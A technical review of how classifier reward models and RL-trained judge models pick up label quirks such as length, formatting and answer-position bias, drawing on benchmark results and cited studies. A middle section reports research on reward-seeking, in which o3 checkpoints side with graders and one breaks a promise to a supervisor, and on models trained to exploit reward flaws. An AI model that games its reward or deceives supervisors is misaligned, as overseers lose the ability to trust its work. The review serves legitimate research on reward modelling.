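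Other complications could make either kind of model more biased than the example suggests. A model trained with log loss matches how often the labels favour a feature only if there are enough labels and it can't memorise individual pairs. Suppose a rare feature separates the two answers in just five training pairs. If labels generally favour that feature 60% of the time, there is an 8% chance that all five will favour it. In that case the training data contains no counterexample, and log loss will keep raising the feature's score for as long as training continues.

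A judge may also treat two answers as equally good when they aren't. Sun and colleagues found that several generative reward models picked the wrong answer 15 to 35% of the time on questions they could solve themselves. Training a 7-billion-parameter judge on a verdict-only reward reduced this gap by 6.9%, while also rewarding the judge's own solution reduced it by 16.2%. If a judge can solve a problem but doesn't use its solution when judging, length could decide pairs that quality should have decided. The example therefore applies to more than just pairs of equally good answers.

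Position works differently from length because developers can randomise the order of the answers. Each position then holds the preferred answer half the time, so p is 0.5 for "the first answer wins". For a text judge trained with log loss, the push is 0.5 − q, which removes any preference for the first answer. With a verdict-only reward, the push is zero for every q. On pairs of equal quality, a judge that always picks the first answer gets the same expected reward as one that picks at random, so training neither creates a position bias on average nor corrects an existing one. To correct the bias, training needs either pairs where the judge can tell which answer is better, because the bias lowers its reward on those pairs, or an extra reward for being right in both orders, such as J1's.

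### Published theory of how preference training learns quirks

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) examines the matching objective in more depth by analysing direct preference optimization (DPO) in a simple model whose preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. Some features are causal, meaning they capture an answer's true quality, and others are spurious, such as length or politeness at a fixed level of quality. In this setting, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' features. A classifier with a scalar head on fixed features has the same form of loss, so the theory also applies to it.

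Let μ be the average feature difference, preferred minus rejected, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of those differences. Moya and colleagues show that while the margins are small, training settles where

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Here θ is the change in the weights from their starting values, and β is a setting in DPO that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. In the 60% example, the only feature is length, with a difference of +1 when the preferred answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The average difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the average squared difference is 1. The equation gives a margin βθ of 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.405.

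With several features, the equation has two sources of spurious weight. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, arises when preferred answers have more of a spurious feature on average. The second, correlation leakage, arises when a spurious feature is correlated with a causal one, and it can occur even if preferred and rejected answers have the same average amount of the spurious feature.

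The two sources can also cancel. Take one measure of quality and one of length, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. Solving the equation gives length a weight proportional to

μ_length − ρ μ_quality

If preferred answers are longer by exactly as much as their quality predicts, the model gives length no weight. The model rewards length if the difference is larger and penalises it if the difference is smaller. So a model that measured quality perfectly and was trained on labels that depended only on quality would not learn a length bias just because good answers tend to be long. A length bias requires either labels that depend directly on length, as in the 60% example, or an imperfect measure of quality that leaves length useful as a clue.

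Moya and colleagues also prove that more data of the same kind won't remove the problem. They split the error on new data into two parts. The part caused by a limited sample shrinks as the sample grows, but the part caused by the spurious weights when the feature's link to quality changes does not. In the 60% example, more labels give the classifier a better estimate of the 60%. The bias does no harm as long as new data have the same correlations as the training data. Ye and colleagues describe the same failure in reward models, where spurious features help lower the Bradley-Terry loss in training and accuracy drops on data where those features no longer go with the preferred answer.

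Moya and colleagues found experimental support for the theory in a setting where its simplest assumptions do not hold. They trained a small neural network on preferences over artificial data that mixed the causal and spurious features together. Accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features pointed to the better option than when they pointed to the worse one. When they reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy was only about 25%, and more training data did not improve it.

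They then trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not affect quality but correlated with it in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of new cases when the correlations were the same, 74% when they were suppressed, and 64% when they were reversed. Adding pairs of nearly equal hotels with random labels to the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

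These experiments show that log loss can teach a model to rely heavily on irrelevant features, so any classifier compared with an RL-trained judge may already be substantially biased. They don't include a model trained by RL on the same data. Scale AI's *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* didn't test RL either, but it compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods, with spurious correlations in either 10% or 90% of the data. The best objective depended on the task. The preference-based methods held up relatively well on mathematical reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that relied on a lot of context.

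### Published theory and experiments on reinforcement learning

On the RL side, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed how training can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. They derived the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, for language models in training. If s is the amount of a trait in an output and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one, the average trait changes in each step by

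ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if the outputs that training makes more likely tend to have more of it. In the 60% example, the trait is choosing the longer answer. Its covariance with the reward is (2p − 1)q(1 − q), the same expression as the push on the judge's margin. This covariance stays positive until every verdict favors the longer answer.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. Only a hidden measure of quality affected the reward, but a second trait was more common among the high-quality outputs. GRPO increased that trait, and reduced it when the researchers made it more common among low-quality outputs instead. A trait that no output had could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

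The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After training, the researchers gave the model wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed its answer.

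When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, changing the hint had almost no effect.

The sharp change looks more like maximizing than matching. A model that matched would follow a hint about half the time if the hint had been right half the time. But this interpretation assumes that the model could not solve many of the problems itself, since otherwise following such a hint would earn less reward than doing the arithmetic. The experiment also had no supervised version for comparison, and the model was answering questions rather than judging answers. The Price equation accounts for a change from one step to the next and doesn't predict where training will end.

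In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address them.

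*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when RL favours reward-seeking (reasoning about reward) over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out less common, provided the training is varied enough.

Training a judge on more varied preference data might also strengthen label quirks such as length bias, because choosing the longer answer can earn reward on many kinds of pairs. In HelpSteer3-Preference, preferred answers were longer on average for general, code and multilingual prompts, while checking whether a program runs helps only with code. This extends the hypothesis beyond reward-seeking, and a classifier trained on the same data might also rely more on length.

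Seeking reward could lead a judge to favour the labels' quirks in a different way. A judge that reasons in words might predict which answer the labeller chose instead of assessing which one is better. It could base this prediction on what it has already learned about labellers, such as their reputation for liking long answers. A reward based only on the verdict would reinforce this approach whenever the prediction was right.

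Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether RL makes a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. They took checkpoints from different stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained the copies on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while the user or OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. In the other set the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured

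grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when the grader wants loops)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader against the other party. The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. It stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and it was more likely to break the promise if it had learned that graders rewarded finishing at all costs.

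To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. The grader gap was 86 percentage points in the model built on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed much less in the model built on Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

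The effect may not appear in every model. In December 2026, a student on the ARENA training course tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers, but the effect did not replicate (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Neither experiment trained a judge on preference labels, so this method has not yet tested whether an RL-trained judge might learn to predict its labellers' tastes instead of judging quality.

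## Comparisons of the two kinds on matched data

A direct test of these predictions would train the same language model on the same labels twice, once as a classifier and once as an RL-trained judge, and then measure how strongly each version rewards a feature unrelated to quality. In the closest published experiment, Zhou and colleagues built the JudgeBiasBench benchmark and used it to test dozens of released and newly trained reward models, including a classifier and an RL-trained judge that both started from Qwen2.5-7B.

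### How JudgeBiasBench measures bias

The benchmark covers 12 biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer: length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting (which the paper calls "beauty"), confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and concrete-looking detail. Two concern the surrounding text: a claim in the prompt that most people prefer the worse answer, and the words "wait, wait, wait" between the answers, which make the second look like a considered revision of the first. The other three are the answer's position, statements of the writer's gender and statements of the writer's race.

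Zhou and colleagues took 500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference for each bias. For the seven surface biases, they had Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrite both answers, adding the feature to the rejected answer and weakening it in the preferred one. For gender and race, they put an identity statement before the preferred answer and did not change the rejected one.

Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer the better one. In an example from the altered data that Zhou and colleagues built for training, a plain reply to "I want to argue with you" lost to a rival that rewriting had turned into a useful guide to debating. To keep such cases out of the benchmark, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, compare the altered answers, and they kept only the pairs where the model's choice still matched the human label. This left 291 pairs for length, 304 for formatting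 and 397 for emotional tone. Two PhD students then checked 100 of the surviving rewrites and found that 95 had the intended feature and 97 kept the original order of quality.

The score is the flip rate:

flip rate = (verdicts right on the original pair but wrong on the altered one) / (verdicts right on the original pair)

Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 original pairs right. After the edits, 14 of those 70 verdicts turn wrong and 5 of the other 30 turn right. The flip rate is 14/70, or 20%, while accuracy falls only from 70% to 61%.

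The filter may have made the test easier for models that judge the way Gemini-2.5-Pro does. Gemini, a prompted judge, can pick the worse answer either because the rewrite improved that answer or because Gemini wrongly favored the added feature. The researchers discarded the pair in both cases. The human check couldn't reveal any such bias because it covered only the surviving pairs.

### Results for released models

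Zhou and colleagues first tested 18 existing models. Length and formatting gave some of the highest flip rates, as this selection shows.

| Model | Kind | Length | Formatting | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Prompted judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted judge | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
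| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 36.2% | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Fine-tuned judge | 23.9% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned judge | 73.8% | 61.9% | 38.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 12.5% | 22.2% | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Classifier | 22.2% | 46.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |

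Neither the classifiers nor the prompted judges are consistently more biased. The study's seven classifiers have an average flip rate of about 25% for length and 36% for formatting, while the seven prompted judges average about 32% for length and 24% for formatting. Identity statements swayed the classifiers more than the prompted judges. One classifier dropped 55% of its correct verdicts when the preferred answer opened with a statement of the writer's race, while no prompted judge exceeded 30%.

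The two Qwen3-8B rows allow a comparison between a prompted judge and a classifier with the same base model. On the nine biases that apply to both, the judge's flip rate is about 21%, nearly twice the classifier's 11.4%. Almost none of this difference comes from formatting, but on length the judge flips more than three times as often. The developers of the Skywork-V2 classifiers curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers. The older Skywork classifier and the Llama classifiers flip about twice as often as the V2 models, so the choice of training data can matter as much as the choice between classifier and judge.

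Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps judges resist bias, citing the low rates of Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, a very large model without a long reasoning stage, has nearly the same overall rate, so general ability could explain the pattern equally well.

They also suggest that fine-tuning a judge encourages reliance on surface features. Auto-J's results fit this, but Selene-1-Mini flips less often than the untrained Llama-3.1-8B (23.9% against 31.6%). None of these fine-tuned judges is an RL-trained judge like RM-R1 or J1.

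### One starting model, trained both ways

For the closer comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary preference pairs sampled from a 65,000-pair dataset. They first trained the judge to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on the judge's verdict, except for a half-point penalty for badly formatted output. They trained the classifier with a hinge loss. A later version of the paper also lists a classifier trained with a contrastive loss, shown in the last row.

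| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, before training | 71.7% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| RL-trained judge | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Classifier, hinge loss | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Classifier, contrastive loss | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |

The RL-trained judge flips less often than either classifier, and less often than it did before training. This is the opposite of what one would expect if RL made a judge absorb quirks more strongly. A hinge-loss classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B has a similar rate of 31.2%, so the high figure isn't peculiar to Qwen. (Zhou and colleagues also trained both kinds on examples designed to counter the biases, which lowered both rates much further.)

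Several features of the experiment could produce a gap of this size without any difference in how the two kinds absorb quirks.

The judge's overall flip rate covers twelve biases, while the classifiers' rates cover nine. A classifier reads one answer at a time, so it can't be tested on position, majority opinion or the inserted "wait". Those three sets hold 1,500 of the benchmark's 4,504 pairs, and the overall rates weight each bias by its number of pairs. If the judge had never flipped on those three sets, its rate on the other nine would be about 31%, below the hinge classifier's rate but slightly above the contrastive classifier's. That is unlikely, because the untrained model flipped on 30 to 34% of its correct verdicts in each of the three sets. If training cut flips by the same proportion for every bias, the judge's rate on the shared nine would be about 19%.

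**The hinge loss is not the Bradley-Terry loss.** The contrastive classifier largely answers this objection. With one preferred and one rejected answer, its loss is

−log [ e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) ] = −log σ((s₁ − s₂)/τ)

where s₁ is the preferred answer's score, s₂ is the rejected answer's and τ is a fixed setting. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the scores rescaled. Its flip rate is about three points below the hinge classifier's, so the choice of loss explains only a small part of the gap.

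The hinge classifier is 3.9 points more accurate than the judge on the original pairs. Its additional correct verdicts may be on close pairs, which are easy to overturn. Even if all of them were on close pairs and every one flipped, removing them would still leave a flip rate of about 30%. The contrastive classifier is nearly as accurate as the judge, so this problem barely affects it.

The higher accuracy might reflect quirks. Preferred answers in HelpSteer3-Preference tend to be longer and have more bold text, so a model that rewards those features gains accuracy on unaltered pairs. For every bias except length, Zhou and colleagues also dropped pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the preferred one. They kept pairs with the opposite imbalance, so length predicts the preferred answer better in the unaltered pairs they used than in the full dataset.

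**Some verdicts flipped for reasons other than the added feature.** The accuracies in the table imply that about a quarter of each trained model's wrong verdicts, and nearly a third of the untrained judge's, became correct after the edits, even though the edits favoured the wrong answer. Rewriting changes more than one feature, and a judge that samples its reasoning can give different verdicts on identical text. The net fall in accuracy, which allows for some of this noise, is still smallest for the judge, at 8 points, compared with 16 for the contrastive classifier and 20 for the hinge classifier.

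The gap therefore looks real, but its cause is unclear. On the nine shared biases, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had a flip rate of about 25%, well below the rates of both classifiers. At least half of the judge's estimated advantage was present before it was trained on preference labels. Some of the rest may come from imitating GPT-4o, a step that Zhou and colleagues don't separate from the RL that followed.

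The comparison also can't show what either model learned from the labels, since nobody measured how often the 65,000 training pairs favour length, formatting or the other features. The paper lists a rate for each bias for the released models but only overall rates for the trained ones, so the judge could be more swayed by length than the classifier and still have the lower average.

Finally, the result is consistent with the mathematics of matching and maximizing. In the idealised example, a matching classifier and a maximizing judge have the same flip rate and differ only on pairs of nearly equal quality. JudgeBiasBench keeps pairs in which one response is clearly better, so it mostly leaves out the cases where maximizing would strengthen a quirk.

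### Reasoning switched on and off

One possible cause of the gap is the judge's written reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage. The same model judged the same pairs in both modes, so neither training nor size could explain a difference.

The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, and added distractions such as a claim about majority opinion, the name of a well-known AI system or a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. For the length test, which used questions with checkable answers, another model made the rejected answer wordier. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

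Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% when the rejected answer became wordier, from 86.6% to 91.8% with a claim about majority opinion, and from 89.2% to 93.8% with irrelevant sentences. Average consistency across all the biases tested rose from about 85% to 91%.

So writing out reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to an irrelevant feature without any training on preference labels. The same mode also raised the judge's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on RewardBench's hard chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on its reasoning questions. If a judge favors the right answer more strongly, length should change its verdict less often, even if its preference for long answers is as strong as before.

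This matters for every result so far. Padding the wrong answer overturns a verdict only when the judge's bonus for padding (b) is larger than the gap in quality it detects between the answers (g). Reasoning could therefore lower the flip rate by raising g without changing b.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a classifier cannot work through a maths problem before scoring it, so it relies on clues such as how detailed the solution looks. This is a reason to expect classifiers to register smaller gaps. On this account, reasoning would raise g during judging. During training, it would also leave less for the surface clue to explain, which would keep b small. The paper bases this argument on the structure of the two models and does not measure the two effects separately.

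### Pairs that control for style

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, comes closer to separating them. It supplies both right and wrong answers in versions with and without extra detail and formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in hard pairs. If a style bonus b adds to the quality gap g, a model chooses correctly on an easy pair when g + b is above zero and on a hard pair when g − b is above zero. Better judgment of quality should therefore raise accuracy on both, while a smaller style bonus should raise accuracy on hard pairs and lower it on easy ones.

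*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared open classifiers and reasoning judges on these pairs. The reasoning judges did better on the hard pairs but worse on the easy ones. A smaller style bonus in the reasoning judges would produce this pattern. But these were existing models with different training data, and long reasoning can also cause a judge to make mistakes on simple pairs, which would lower its easy score regardless of any style bonus.

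Wu and colleagues also trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, in both ways. They used 20,000 pairs, 14,621 from Skywork and the rest from code and maths datasets. In the fast mode, the model reads both answers and immediately outputs A or B, and is trained with a supervised loss of the Bradley-Terry type. In the slow mode, it reasons before its verdict and is trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the labelled verdict, 0 for the other and −1 for a badly formatted output.

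| Version of Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict, supervised training only | 87.8% | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| Reasoning, RL only | 87.6% | 83.4% | 70.7% |
| Reasoning, supervised training then RL | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |

The first two rows are the cleanest contrast, because each version had one kind of training and both read the two answers together. The reasoning judge scored no higher on RewardBench, but it scored 3.3 points higher on RM-Bench, where style is deliberately misleading in some pairs, and 6.3 points higher on JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning questions. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, its lead on RM-Bench was 7.2 points, but the RL-only judge fell to 55.1% on JudgeBench, often because it never reached a definite verdict.

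These are overall scores, and RM-Bench includes maths and code, where reasoning helps a judge find the error, so some of the gain probably comes from a larger g rather than a smaller b. In the fully trained 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected the immediate verdict on 12% of RM-Bench pairs but made it wrong on 4.2%.

The supervised version isn't quite a standard classifier either. It reads both answers, and its loss is different. The usual loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to raw scores, but as Wu and colleagues write it, the formula applies to the probabilities of the letters A and B. If 60% of labels favour the longer of two equally good answers, this loss is lowest when the two probabilities differ by 0.405, which means the longer answer gets a probability of about 70%. Even this supervised loss would therefore exaggerate a weak quirk.

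Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a standard classifier built on the same base model as Wu and colleagues' reasoning judge. It was trained on 20 million annotated examples by their estimate, a thousand times as many as their judge. It scores higher than the judge on RewardBench (93.7% against 91.9%) and JudgeBench (73.4% against 72.4%), but lower on RM-Bench (82.6% against 88.2%). This too suggests that a reasoning judge is less affected by misleading style than a classifier of similar overall strength.

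Better labels can close much of that gap. A 70-billion-parameter Llama classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, close to the 82.7% scored by J1's judge of the same size. An earlier Llama classifier of that size, trained on different data, scored 73.8%. Wang and colleagues also report that generative reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 labels did better still. Since those labels favour longer answers and bold text, the result suggests that a generative model can learn from quirky labels without losing accuracy on a style-controlled test. It doesn't show whether the generative model rewards length and bold text less than the classifier does.

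### Creative writing

Judges can't check creative writing against a correct answer. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness*, to test judges under this condition. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed any with serious grammatical or factual errors. Trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

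Averaged over both languages, the three reasoning reward models, all from the RM-R1 family, chose the annotators' preferred text about 65% of the time. The four classifiers averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing, so the gap is about 12 points. The headline gap is 29 points because it compares the classifiers' average with the 81.8% that the best reasoning model scored in its better language.

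| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (classifier) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B (classifier) | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models differ by 25 points in English, about twice the average gap between the two kinds. The weaker one also scores below the best classifier in both languages. A judge's training before RL therefore seems to matter a great deal. For example, RM-R1's instruction-based versions are first trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

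The classifier average also has problems. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about classifiers in general. Its English scores also match Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The most extreme genre scores come from very few pairs. For instance, AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry would result from two correct verdicts out of 11.

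The larger problem for a study of quirks is length. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, because a minority of very long texts raises the average. In Chinese, the averages are about 1,870 and 1,460. Favoring longer texts would raise a judge's accuracy on these pairs, and training a classifier not to favor them would lower its accuracy. The 81.8% could therefore reflect better literary judgment, a stronger length bias or both. Comparing accuracy on pairs where the preferred text is shorter with accuracy on pairs where it is longer would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

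Ying and colleagues also tested 14 prompted judges, which averaged 53.9% accuracy. Those with strong reasoning did no better than the others, and the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. OpenAI's o3 chose the preferred English text 48.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no separate reasoning stage. Jayarao and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from reasoning on RewardBench, where many questions have right answers. Reasoning may protect a judge from surface features mainly by helping it find mistakes. If so, it would offer less protection on stories, essays and advice, the tasks for which developers most need a reward model.

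### Planting a quirk of known strength

In all of these comparisons, nobody knows how strongly the training labels favoured the features being tested. An experimenter could avoid this problem by planting a quirk in the labels, such as making the longer of two equally good answers win 60% of the time, and then training both kinds of model on those labels. No published study appears to have done this.

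The closest work, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), plants a shortcut but trains only classifiers. Each artificial "answer" is a list of numbers, some of which reflect its true quality while others are spurious. One setting controls how closely the spurious numbers track quality directly, and another controls how strongly they correlate with the numbers that reflect quality. The labels depend only on quality, with some random error. These settings give exact control over the shortcut, but the models are a linear scorer and a small neural network. Neither reads text, so the design has no direct equivalent for a judge that reasons in words.

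A second experiment shows why a test with a planted quirk would need a control. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained Bradley-Terry classifiers on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. At 50%, the labels contain no information about quality or length. Yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with random ones. A classifier can therefore favour long answers even when its labels do not. If an experiment planted a 60% preference for length and the classifier ended up at 70%, the excess might come from the network rather than the labels. Training both kinds of judge on labels with no preference for length would show how much length bias each has that does not come from the labels.

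The experiment would also need to separate reasoning from the training objective, because most existing comparisons change both at once. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) supplies a missing piece. It describes a judge that writes out its reasoning but learns by maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the labels. Part of each update makes a line of reasoning more likely according to how much it supports the labelled preference. In the idealised case, such a judge should match the strength of a quirk as a classifier does, even though it reasons in words and trains with a form of policy gradient. With it, an experimenter could fill every combination:

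| | Log loss | Verdict-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | GRAM | A judge trained by RL to output only a letter |
| Reasoning, then a verdict | Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | RM-R1 |

If all four versions started from the same model, a difference between the columns would suggest that the objective matters, and a difference between the rows would suggest that the reasoning does. The two responses in each test pair would have to be equally good apart from the planted feature, because the predictions for the two objectives differ on such pairs. If the labels favor the feature in 60% of these pairs and the model starts with no preference, then by the earlier calculations the judge would favor it 60% of the time under log loss and about 88% of the time under a verdict-only reward with β = 0.1. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect that difference.

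## Order effects in pairwise judges

A pairwise judge can favour an answer for coming first, whether or not its training used RL, while a classifier can't because it scores each answer without seeing the other. *FiRE* (2026), a study of judges for machine translation, tested a supervised model called MT-Ranker that compares two translations. Its two larger versions picked the same winner in both orders for 68.5% and 62.7% of pairs, while judges built on the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 76.5%.

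Classifiers can still respond to order within a single text. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question among positions A to D, all five of their classifiers favoured some positions over others, with deviations of 2 to 28%.

If an RL-trained judge favours answers in one position, the bias may come from its starting model, from training data in which the better answer appears in that position too often, or from the RL itself.

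### What the judges start with

Researchers usually test for order effects by showing a judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and measuring how often its choice changes. Unlike the flip rate, this reversal rate is a share of all pairs. A judge that guessed at random would reverse its choice half the time.

Some untrained models do worse than that. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models on 1,120 pairs and found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Guessing can't explain the Llama figure, so that model must often choose a response by its position.

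Order effects vary widely in size between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much the rate of choosing the first answer differed from 50% for 21 prompted judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a common starting point for RL-trained judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in both orderings for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for one position.

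*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to favour the last option. It suggests that this happens because their training texts usually put the conclusion after the reasoning, so a later answer resembles a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, showed a similar pattern.

Swapping the order of two answers most often reverses a judge's verdict when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). As with length, a judge that gets better at assessing quality can therefore reverse its verdicts less often even if its preference for one position is just as strong. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes the related point that the pairs contributing most to inconsistency scores often matter least for ranking models.

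### Uneven order in the training data

If the preferred answer comes first in 60% of the training pairs, training rewards a judge for favoring the first answer, just as it rewarded favoring the longer answer in the earlier example. Shuffling the order of the answers removes that incentive.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested several released judges on six sets of pairs in the original order, the reverse order and a random mixture. They measured the gap between each judge's best and worst accuracy. The gap averaged 22.1 points for RRM-7B, the smaller judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). On one instruction-following set, RRM-7B's accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, although it is prompted to ignore order.

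A version of RM-R1 built on the same 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model had an average gap of only 6.2 points. Both judges were trained with GRPO and a reward of +1 or −1, so neither the starting model nor the basic reward accounts for the difference. The difference could come from the training pairs, their order or the prompt.

Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers while training their judge, Rubric-ARM, which checks answers against a list of criteria that a second model writes. Its average gap was 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a similar system that had only supervised training. Rubric-ARM was also more accurate on most of the sets, so better judgment may explain part of its smaller gap.

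### J1 with and without a consistency reward

J1 gives the clearest view of RL's effect, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 17,000 pairs used ordinary user prompts, with the worse answer written for a deliberately altered version of the prompt. The other 5,000 each paired a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one.

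One version of the judge saw each pair in a single random order. Another saw both orders in the same batch. A third also saw both orders but was rewarded only if it chose correctly in both.

That last rule changes the incentive on pairs where the judge can't tell which answer is better. Suppose it picks the first answer with probability f. An ordinary verdict reward averages 0.5 whatever f is. If the outputs for the two orders are independent, the chance of being right in both is

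f(1 − f)

This is highest, at 0.25, when f is 0.5, and falls to zero when the judge always picks the same slot. The consistency reward therefore penalises favouring one slot even when the judge detects no difference in quality.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and on the 350 harder pairs of JudgeBench. The table gives reversals for pairwise judges and ties for pointwise ones.

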